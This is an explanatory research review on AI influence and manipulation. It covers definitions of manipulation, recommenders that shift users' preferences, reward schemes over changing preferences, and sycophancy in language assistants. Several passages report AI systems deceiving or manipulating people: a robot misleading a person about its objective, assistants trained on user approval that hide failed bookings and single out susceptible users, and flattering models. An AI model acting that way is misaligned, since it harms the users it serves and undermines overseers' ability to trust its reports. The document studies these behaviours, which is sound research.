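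The researchers would test each version with attentive drivers, drivers playing a game on a phone, and drivers with a reason not to give way, such as a bonus for arriving first. A person should also drive behind the automated car, because that person would suffer if it hesitated. The researchers would count collisions and near misses for everyone and time each merge.

To reliably detect a difference in collision rates as small as the one in the 2025 virtual-reality experiment (3% against 1%), the study would need about 760 merges in each condition, and more if each person drives many of them.

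A response model might well make merging safer around attentive drivers and more dangerous around inattentive ones. If so, its overall effect would depend on how common inattention is. Suppose it caused two extra crashes in every 100 merges with inattentive drivers, and one driver in 20 was inattentive. That would be one extra crash per 1,000 merges overall. The obstacle model would be safer only if its hesitation caused fewer extra crashes than that.

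Some of the phones should ring only after the car has started to move over. If a driver has just braked for the car, that is good evidence that she is paying attention, so a car that relies on her recent behaviour will be least prepared if she then looks down.

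## When influence becomes manipulation

A machine can keep everyone physically safe and still influence people in ways they would object to. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and philosophers have not agreed on one even for manipulation between people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that definitions draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

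### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. It may never act on that incentive if it lacks the data or the ability to discover how. It could also manipulate someone without any incentive, since even a system with random settings has a tiny chance of manipulating people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues still consider incentives crucial, because designers can change them and because much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice probably comes from them.

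By their definition, a system intends to influence someone if its behaviour makes sense as the result of planning how the influence will serve some objective, whether or not it has a mind. This excludes a recommender that shows a harmful video once while trying out options at random. One possible test is to change the situation so that the system's usual behaviour no longer affects the person, then see whether it finds another way to affect her. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, which is awkward for regulators. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) reads the Act's ban on manipulative techniques as applying only where a system uses them "purposefully".

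Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues call influence persuasion if she knows about it and agrees, and coercion if she knows but does not agree. Covert influence need not involve lies. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

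Harm is the hardest of the four to define because it requires a comparison. If the baseline is the person as she was before, learning something from the news counts as harm. If the baseline is how she would have changed without the system, somebody has to decide whether "without" means a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would include a tutoring program that picks maths exercises to help a student learn.

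### The car, the robot and the drone

A car that edges forward at a four-way stop has an incentive to make other drivers wait, because it gets across sooner if they do. It also has intent if it chose the movement by predicting their responses. If engineers programmed it to inch forward, as Google's engineers did, the intent was theirs. But edging forward works only because drivers see and understand it, so it is hardly covert, and most definitions would not count it as manipulation.

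Merging ahead of someone is just as open but closer to coercion, which in one definition means leaving a person only one acceptable option. Once the car moves over, the driver's only alternative to braking is a crash. The car that nudges into a driver's lane to find out whether she is paying attention is more covert, because she sees the movement but may well take it for an abandoned merge.

The robot that carries a single plate has all four features. It earns more reward by holding back, it plans around the person's beliefs, it relies on her not suspecting this, and it halves her reward. It also deceives her about its own objective. Losey and Sadigh contrast it with earlier robots whose designers intended them to deceive. Nobody programmed this one to mislead, and it arrived at the trick by maximising its reward against a model of a trusting person. When a similar robot misled a simulated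 person about pushing a table, she ended up better off. A definition of manipulation that requires harm would therefore include the plate case but not the table case, though the robot used the same kind of trick in both.

The drone that keeps people guessing is a borderline case. Its formula explicitly rewards it for their uncertainty, and it plans its movements to increase that reward. But it stops people from forming a true belief rather than giving them a false one, and they may well notice that they cannot predict it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. The drone's objective was certainly hidden, but its influence was only partly hidden, and the harm was at most a short wait. The formula is more worrying than the experiment, because the same reward would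 favour keeping people uncertain about something important.

### Can a machine manipulate people it does not model?

A planner that treats people as obstacles cannot plan to influence them, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe leaving people's responses out of the model as hiding an incentive. The machine plans with a false model in which it has no influence on people, even though influencing them would still raise its reward. Removing the incentive would mean limiting what the machine can do to people or changing its reward, for instance by penalising influence.

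A hidden incentive can reappear when the training method changes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Its accuracy can rise without anyone changing their mind, for example if inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away and the remaining readers are more predictable.

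In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable afterwards, which reduces later errors. An ordinary learner guessed zero, because its training corrected only its present errors. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and learners often guessed above 0.5. Those that happened to guess high made smaller errors afterwards, so copies of them spread without any learner having to work out that a bad guess would reduce its later errors.

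Krueger and colleagues changed how a simulated news recommender was trained but kept its measure of success the same, and users' interests shifted earlier, faster and further. They had built the simulated users to change in response to what they saw, so the result doesn't show how easily real readers change. It does show that a change in training method alone can lead a recommender to exploit such shifts. The researchers also tried rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

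A system that learns to maximise reward over time does not even need a population of competitors. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the system just received, s′ is the new situation, η sets how fast the system learns, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula has no term for beliefs or preferences. If an article changes its reader, the change appears in s′ and in later rewards, as a change in the weather would for a robot working outdoors.

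In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a Q-learning recommender learned to shift the preferences of simulated users. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the recommender polarised users with its early choices, then succeeded more consistently with content that catered to the polarisation. The recommender had no model of its simulated users, and the machine in Chasnov and colleagues' bar game also had no model of the real people it steered to its own optimum.

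Leaving people's responses out of a machine's model prevents manipulation only if the machine chooses its actions solely from that model. A machine that also learns from results can still come to manipulate people, and the two kinds of machine are sometimes hard to tell apart. For example, a company might test several versions of a planner that treats other drivers as obstacles, and keep whichever crosses junctions fastest. The chosen version could intimidate other drivers, even though no version predicts that they will give way.

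Defenders of explicit models of people concede that such models make influence more effective, as the single plate shows. But a designer with such a model can also calculate how much a plan would change someone and penalise the plan for it, as the courteous car did for inconvenience. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares leaving influence out of the model to trying to make an algorithm fair by withholding people's race or sex from it. The paper adds that anyone who wants to influence people can already do so by rewarding a system for it, whereas avoiding unwanted influence is much harder.

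This seems right, but it assumes that designers want to apply the penalty and can read the model. A system may represent the world in concepts unlike ours, so that outsiders would not recognise its plans to influence someone. Models built for defence carry a risk too. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that systems designed to account for users who game them may end up manipulating those users.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

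Penalising influence also requires deciding which influence is bad, which is especially difficult when the influence changes what a person wants. Most methods for making AI systems do what people want assume that each person has one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues let it change. In this report's notation, the machine's action now affects both the state of the world and the person's θ:

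P(x^(t+1), θ^(t+1) | x^t, θ^t, u_R^t)

They use θ broadly, for anything that affects how she evaluates what the machine does, including her beliefs and moods.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he stays one for as long as it keeps coming. These are the scores he would give each action:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy content |
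|---|---|---|
| **Bob as he naturally is** | 10 | −100 |
| **Bob as a conspiracy theorist** | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the scores that Bob gives at each moment. Over a horizon of H steps, leaving him alone earns 10H. Showing him the content earns −100 at first and 100 at every later step:

−100 + 100(H − 1)

With a horizon of two, leaving him alone scores 20 and influencing him scores 0. With a horizon of three, influencing him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, and the gap keeps growing as the horizon lengthens. Even without any concept of a conspiracy theorist, a Q-learning system facing the same scores indefinitely would influence him whenever its discount factor γ was above 0.55.

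A stronger objection from Bob would only lengthen the horizon needed to make influence optimal. Even if he scored the first exposure at −10,000, any horizon above 112 would be enough. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove this more generally for permanent changes in someone's preferences. If the average score per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a long enough horizon makes influence optimal, however low the scores are at first. Bob could object more strongly as the horizon grew, but his conspiracy-theorist self could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

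Adding up the scores also assumes that a point is worth the same before and after a person is influenced. Suppose a person naturally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and after being influenced scores them at 25 and 20. The person prefers to be left alone in both cases, but a system that maximizes the total still influences them at every step except the last, because the influenced self gives higher scores to everything.

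### Serving preferences that someone has left behind

The system could instead judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. If he starts out sceptical, it leaves him alone. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy content, and if he loses interest, it draws him back in to satisfy preferences he no longer has. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this lock-in. Periodically asking Bob what he wants may not help, because once he is locked in, he will ask for more of the same.

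They describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie wants at the outset. If he approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

A system that acts on a person's initial preferences can also end up changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unaided, so the system motivates him. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

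### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight notions of what it means to serve someone whose preferences change. The names below simplify some of theirs.

| Notion | Whose preferences score each action | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that moment | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | The person's at the end | Does the same, even with a horizon of one |
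| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks people in, and makes the poet miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Cannot improve on that path, and still pushes the poet |
| Constrained | The person's at that moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's at that moment, with a horizon of one | Serves clickbait, and cannot plan ahead |
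| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and it can still push the poet |
| Unanimous | Every set she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Some of these notions are close to current practice. Recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over time roughly follow the real-time notion, and language models trained on the ratings people give after reading a reply roughly follow the final one. The final notion gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because it leaves out every objection they had along the way. One exposure turns Bob into someone who scores that exposure at 100, so exposing him scores higher than leaving him alone, even if the system looks only one step ahead.

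The unanimous notion, which the researchers propose themselves, allows a policy π only if every possible self expects to do at least as well under it as under inaction:

E[R_θ | π] ≥ E[R_θ | inaction] for every θ

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it cannot improve for one self without making another worse off. This can allow useful influence. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. But Bob's natural self objects to any conspiracy content, so the system can do nothing in his case.

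Carroll, Foote and colleagues use tiny examples only to show that each notion can fail, not how often it would. They also assume that the system has full information about every reward function a person might have and how each action would change it. Real systems would have much less information, which makes the problem harder.

Another example suggests that no formula of this kind could work everywhere. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants more. Her scores are identical to Bob's, with the nudge replacing the conspiracy content. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the scores must treat them the same way.

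### Why a shorter horizon helps only partly

With a horizon of two, the real-time system does not influence Bob. Shorter horizons also rule out influence that takes many steps, such as gradually getting a user addicted, because a system that looks only a few steps ahead cannot discover it in training.

Clickbait attracts clicks immediately, but users later stop trusting the recommendations. A system that optimises only for the next step will recommend it, while one with a longer horizon can learn that the later loss outweighs the clicks. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait could also make it worthwhile for the system to get users addicted.

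A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, which looks short-sighted, but it chose the one it predicted would lead to the most watching over the whole session. That prediction depends on what the system will recommend next. Each time the company retrains the system on new data, it learns which videos work best given what it now recommends after them, and can then choose slightly better ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same behaviour as planning the whole session in advance. In practice, the predictions are imperfect and users keep changing, so nobody knows how close real recommenders come to this behaviour.

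### Whose preferences should count?

If the mathematics cannot determine which preferences to serve, someone has to make a moral judgement. Suppose Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger.

One argument for honouring her earlier request is that she made it because she expected to be tempted. People often ask others to hold them to a plan in this way, and the assistant has had less chance to influence an earlier preference. The argument for following her present wishes is that she is the one living her life now, and an assistant that overrules her is being paternalistic. Parfit discusses a theory of rationality on which people should act on their present aims, without giving special weight to their later aims.

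Diana's later self knows how things turned out. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a nudge might pass this test by manipulating people into approving of it, as Bob's would. He suggests that people must agree both before and after that the nudge is good for them. The unanimous notion extends this idea to a whole series of actions. It protects Bob, but it also rules out getting Diana off the couch, because she doesn't agree beforehand.

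Pettigrew has also proposed that people deciding for themselves should take a weighted average of what their different selves want. This allows compromise, but someone has to choose the weights, and a person who reconsiders them at every decision may never carry out a consistent plan. Paul had argued that there is no rational basis for decisions that change who one is, and was not convinced by the proposal. Others appeal to what a person would want if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. That might be the best standard in principle, but no assistant can put Alice in that state and ask her.

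A more practical approach is to ask people about the influence itself. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. It could later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. This approach relies on what users say they want rather than what they click, but the company might earn less if it respected their answers.

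Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, question whether people have stable preferences. They draw on research showing that people's preferences depend on how they are asked about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate. People also come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were weak before. So a system that asks people what they want may already be influencing them.

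Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to govern how preferences develop instead of picking one set to satisfy. Changes in a person's preferences should be coherent, grounded in good information, free of manipulation and open to her own reflective approval, and they should leave her with more power over her life. This standard explains the difference between Bob's case and Diana's better than the eight notions do, since conspiracy content presumably misinforms Bob, whereas exercise does not misinform Diana. But someone still has to judge what counts as good information or manipulation, and Bob, as a conspiracy theorist, would dispute the verdict.

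*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) proposes that an AI system should pull a user less strongly towards her earlier values when her circumstances change suddenly. In the paper's simulation, this let the user move away from her old values, and she did better still when the system also learned her new ones faster. This approach would ease lock-in, but if the system caused the change itself, as it did with Bob, pulling him less strongly towards his old values would only help complete that change.

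The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a proposal by Klassen and colleagues to judge how satisfied people are over a whole sequence of events, so that the right action can depend on what happened earlier. Such a rule could give less weight to preferences the system itself had produced. This would protect Bob but also discount Diana's new enthusiasm for exercise.

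## What language assistants do to the people who use them

The recommender that changes Bob is imaginary, but many people now take advice from language assistants trained partly on users' approval. ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users by 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). A language assistant affects people mostly through what it writes. Its model of people is implicit in what it has learned from text rather than programmed, so researchers have to elicit it by asking the assistant to predict what people will do.

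### Do language models expect people to be rational?

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, described pairs of gambles to several leading models of 2024 and asked which one a person would choose. They had records of real people's answers to 9,831 such problems, with at least 15 people answering each. They compared the predictions with these answers, and also with a simple rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. These are the results when the models wrote out their reasoning first:

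| | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| **People** | 0.48 | |

GPT-4o followed the rule much more closely than Llama 3 70B did, but predicted people's choices no better. Its predictions were roughly those of the noisily rational model with dollars as the reward and β set far too high. Without written reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

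People make a similar mistake about one another. In an older experiment, participants saw 47 choices someone had made between groups of sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Their rankings fitted a model in which the person chooses almost perfectly rationally, and GPT-4o's rankings correlated with theirs at 0.97. So an assistant can seem perceptive, because it interprets people as they interpret each other, and still be bad at predicting what they will do. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the gambles, so a human adviser might have predicted them no better.

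More recent models expect people to be less rational than machines. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the level-k model, a level-1 player expects random guesses, averaging 50, and picks 33. A level-2 player picks 22, and higher levels approach zero. When told they were playing against humans, 21 of the models typically guessed about 20. Most of those 21 guessed zero or close to it when told they were playing against other AI models.

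A guess of 20 wins if the average is 30. An average of 30 is a sensible estimate, since Kim reports that people's most common guesses are between about 22 and 33. Kim interprets the difference between the two guesses as self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models were probably trained on results from three decades of research on this game.

HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes a worse result from games of the same type. Models including ChatGPT and Claude expected too much logic from their human opponents, whether first-year students or experienced scientists, and often lost by playing "too smart". The two findings are compatible, because a model can allow for human error but not allow for enough of it. If a group of people averages 36, the winning number is 24, and a model's guess of 20 is still too low.

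Several studies test what models would choose for themselves, which matters when a model has to play the part of a person. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) finds that leading reasoning models make choices under risk that are close to those of a rational maximiser, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that reasoning before answering makes many kinds of model more rational. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), however, report that more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often give rational answers to questions about beliefs.

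Models can also make human-like choices for different reasons than people do. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium products. Cues such as describing the purchase as a treat made every model more likely to pick the premium version, as they do with people. In people, such cues reduce attention to price and increase attention to quality. Among the ten models that could be checked more closely, only 26% of model and cue combinations showed both effects. Larger models and written reasoning did not reliably bring the choices closer to human ones.

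None of these studies tested how well a 2026 model predicts which gamble people will take, so they do not show whether Liu and colleagues' result still holds. It seems likely that current models have learned that people depart from rationality but use this unevenly.

### When a model plays the user

Testing an assistant on real people is slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model play the user. If they also train the assistant on these conversations, it learns whatever works on the simulated user. The cooking agents that trained with copies of themselves had a similar problem, because they learned to work with a partner that didn't act like a person.

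*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulated customers with 451 people who played the same role with the same service agent. The 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order, came from a benchmark that normally uses a simulated customer. Each simulator's score, out of 100, averaged six kinds of similarity to people, such as communication style, reactions to errors and ratings of the agent afterwards. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator scored 76.0, and four models specially trained to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

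The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas a person might have complained. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated the agent too generously afterwards, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Zhou and colleagues' human customers were following written instructions, and people who had really lost a booking might have been even less patient.

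The size and direction of the error in simulating users depend on the simulator, the task and the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that simulated the user changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulations overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. They were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

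Simulated people also tend to accept what they read. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) compares the reasons real and simulated people give for liking or rejecting product ideas. One person doubted that plant-based ingredients could give enough protection, while a simulated respondent might list them as an attraction because the product description presented them as one. An assistant that practised persuasion on such respondents would learn that repeating a sales pitch works.

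*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) describes a human decision as a rational choice plus a correction, and argues that a language model can reliably stand in for a person only where the correction is small. That would make language models least reliable as simulated users in studies of manipulation, which often exploits people's departures from rational choice. Testing the simulator first may not help. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers made a simulated user favour one agent in its feedback. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but four sets of tests for judging simulators failed to detect the bias.

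### How training on approval rewards influence

An assistant's training usually involves a second model of people. Raters compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which reply the raters will prefer. The developers then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The usual reward model treats raters as noisily rational, using a reply's score as its reward and setting β to 1.

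If raters prefer reply A to reply B 60% of the time, the reward model has to score A about 0.41 higher than B. The difference is the same whether every rater picks A 60% of the time or 60% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of 60% of raters preferring direct answers and 40% preferring careful caveats. An assistant that maximises the score will be direct with everyone. Gârbacea adds that averaging over contradictory preferences makes the reward model easier to exploit, so an assistant can learn replies that score well without satisfying anyone.

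Companies can also train on feedback from users themselves, such as a thumbs-up. As in Bob's case, if a reply changes a user's mind, she rates it according to her new views, which gives the assistant an influence incentive even within a single reply.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested where this incentive could lead in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, in four kinds of conversation: therapy, help with bookings, advice on what to do, and political questions. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers repeatedly trained the models to imitate the highest-rated conversations and avoid the lowest-rated ones.

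The assistants reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. The booking assistant learned to hide failed bookings, and the therapy assistant encouraged harmful habits in users who wanted to hear that they were fine. In one version, only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation. The assistant learned to recognise these users from what they wrote and manipulated them, while behaving well with everyone else.

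An example shows why so few susceptible users are enough. Suppose ordinary users rate an honest reply 7 out of 10 and a manipulative one 3, while susceptible users rate the honest reply 5 and the manipulative one 9.

| Assistant's behaviour | Average rating with 2% susceptible |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 6.96 |
| Manipulates everyone | 3.12 |
| Manipulates only susceptible users | 7.04 |

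The assistant gains only 0.08 points by targeting susceptible users, but it loses nothing with the others, so training can still reinforce this behaviour. A developer would have more trouble detecting it, because a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including no susceptible users.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. One mixed ordinary safety training into each round, and the other had a separate model remove conversations it judged harmful before the assistant learned from them. Both helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes leaving manipulation that was harder to notice. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

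Those models are now old and were small even then, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a current assistant behaves. It does show that training on approval alone can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, even if nobody asks for it. The researchers wrote the susceptible users themselves, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward manipulation. Real people might be more suspicious, or might find the replies less convincing than a language model did. The simulators also tend to be too agreeable, which is another reason to think the experiment exaggerates the danger.

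### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached real users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make the effect worse in some cases.

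The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, though a trial that measures approval will favour a model trained to win it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the launch specifically measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the favourable numbers and released the update.

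The OpenAI case is better evidence than a simulation that user feedback can push a deployed assistant towards flattery. But the only diagnosis of the cause is OpenAI's own, and several things changed at once. Williams and colleagues' models also learned to pick out susceptible users, which OpenAI did not report of its model.

Sycophancy persisted after the update but has not grown steadily since. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. In each message, a user described a decision and mentioned which way they were leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but there was no significant trend among models released since 2024. The comparison covers only first replies to fairly impersonal questions, so it would miss an assistant that becomes more flattering over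 a long conversation.

### What conversation logs show

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for three ways an assistant might disempower someone: distorting her beliefs about reality, replacing her own value judgements, or leading her to act against her values. They used a language model to classify the conversations while protecting users' privacy. For example, an assistant that has heard only one side of an argument might agree that a user's partner is manipulative, then write a breakup message that she sends unchanged.

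Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious potential to distort someone's beliefs, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 77,000 such cases daily. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025.

Users rated the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user regretted acting on the assistant's value judgements or sending messages it had written. They stayed high when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. False beliefs are therefore an especially difficult problem for training on approval, because a user who believes something untrue has no reason to give the reply a thumbs-down.

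The users often asked the assistant what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and accepted its answer with little resistance. Most definitions of manipulation would exclude much of this influence, since the users asked for it and could see it.

Conversation logs are good evidence of how often something happens in ordinary use, which simulations and experiments cannot provide, but they do not show what the same person would have done without the assistant. Someone who sends an angry message that Claude drafted might have written an angrier one alone, or asked a friend who would have agreed with everything they said. Most of the study's figures describe the potential for harm, judged from the text, because the researchers could rarely see what happened after the conversation ended. The rise over time is also hard to interpret, because the users and their reasons for using Claude may have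 changed along with the models.

### Flattery in controlled experiments

Researchers can get the missing comparison by randomly assigning people to different assistants, or to none. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, some participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant. Those given a sycophantic assistant became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

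Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison was with an assistant designed not to be sycophantic. It shows the effect of sycophancy, but not whether people would have been better off without an assistant. They also describe a study by Rathje and colleagues (2025) on four divisive political issues, in which standard models had no effect on people's attitudes, but models designed to be either more or less sycophantic sometimes did.

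In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, run in March 2026, 1,510 Americans each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, or how to estimate a tax bill. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no conversation, a conversation with an ordinary chatbot, or a conversation with a chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The conversations lasted up to four minutes and used either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

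If flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to have this effect. It did the reverse:

| | Arguments supporting the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups' choices |
|---|---|---|
| **No conversation** | | 1.03 |
| **Ordinary chatbot** | 62% | 0.81 |
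| **More sycophantic chatbot** | 77% | 1.00 |

The gaps are in standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth even though it was clearly sycophantic, while the more sycophantic one left it almost unchanged. The extra flattery therefore cancelled most of the benefit of the advice, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that more flattery makes people less willing to reconsider. The studies seem to disagree mainly because they compare the assistant with different alternatives.

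The gap could shrink without people choosing better, if both groups moved towards the same mistake. But on tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by about 0.12 standard deviations. The gap also narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot mentioned more facts or gave more opposing arguments. Most of the other tasks have no right answer, and people's greater confidence in their choices could be a benefit or a result of flattery.

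The participants rated the chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable when it was made more sycophantic than it already was. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the flattering assistant. People may like some agreement but notice when it becomes excessive, or they may want more of it after a quarrel than when estimating taxes.

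### Can users see through it?

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their result with a model in which people know that assistants flatter them and correct for it. Each user starts with an estimate, μ, of the best choice. The assistant has its own information, s, which is imperfect but unbiased. It sends each user a message that leans her way:

m = s + kd

Here d is +1 for a user who leans up and −1 for one who leans down, and k is how sycophantic the assistant is. The user does not know k, but expects it to be k̄ on average. She subtracts the flattery she expects, then takes a weighted average of her own estimate and what is left of the advice:

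choice = (1 − w)μ + w(m − k̄d)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is higher when her own estimate is less certain and the advice is more reliable. Subtracting one user's choice from the other's gives the change that advice makes to the gap between them:

change in gap = w[2(k − k̄) − (μ_up − μ_down)]

If users expect the right amount of flattery, k equals k̄ and the first term disappears. The gap then shrinks no matter how sycophantic the assistant is, because both users recover the same information and move towards it. A naive user expects less flattery than she gets, so she takes some of the flattery as evidence that she was right.

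In an invented example, two people are deciding how much of $1,000 to put into shares. One leans towards $700 and the other towards $300, so they start $400 apart. The assistant's information points to $500, and both people give its advice a weight of one half.

| Flattery in the advice | Flattery users expect | Advice to each | Final choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $600 and $400 | $600 and $400 | $200 |
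| $100 | None | $600 and $400 | $650 and $350 | $300 |
| $300 | $100 | $800 and $200 | $700 and $300 | $400 |
| $300 | None | $800 and $200 | $750 and $250 | $500 |

The first and third rows resemble the experiment. People who were used to ordinary chatbots moved closer together after talking to one, but a chatbot that flattered them more than they expected left the gap between them about the same. They would have discounted the extra flattery too if they had expected it.

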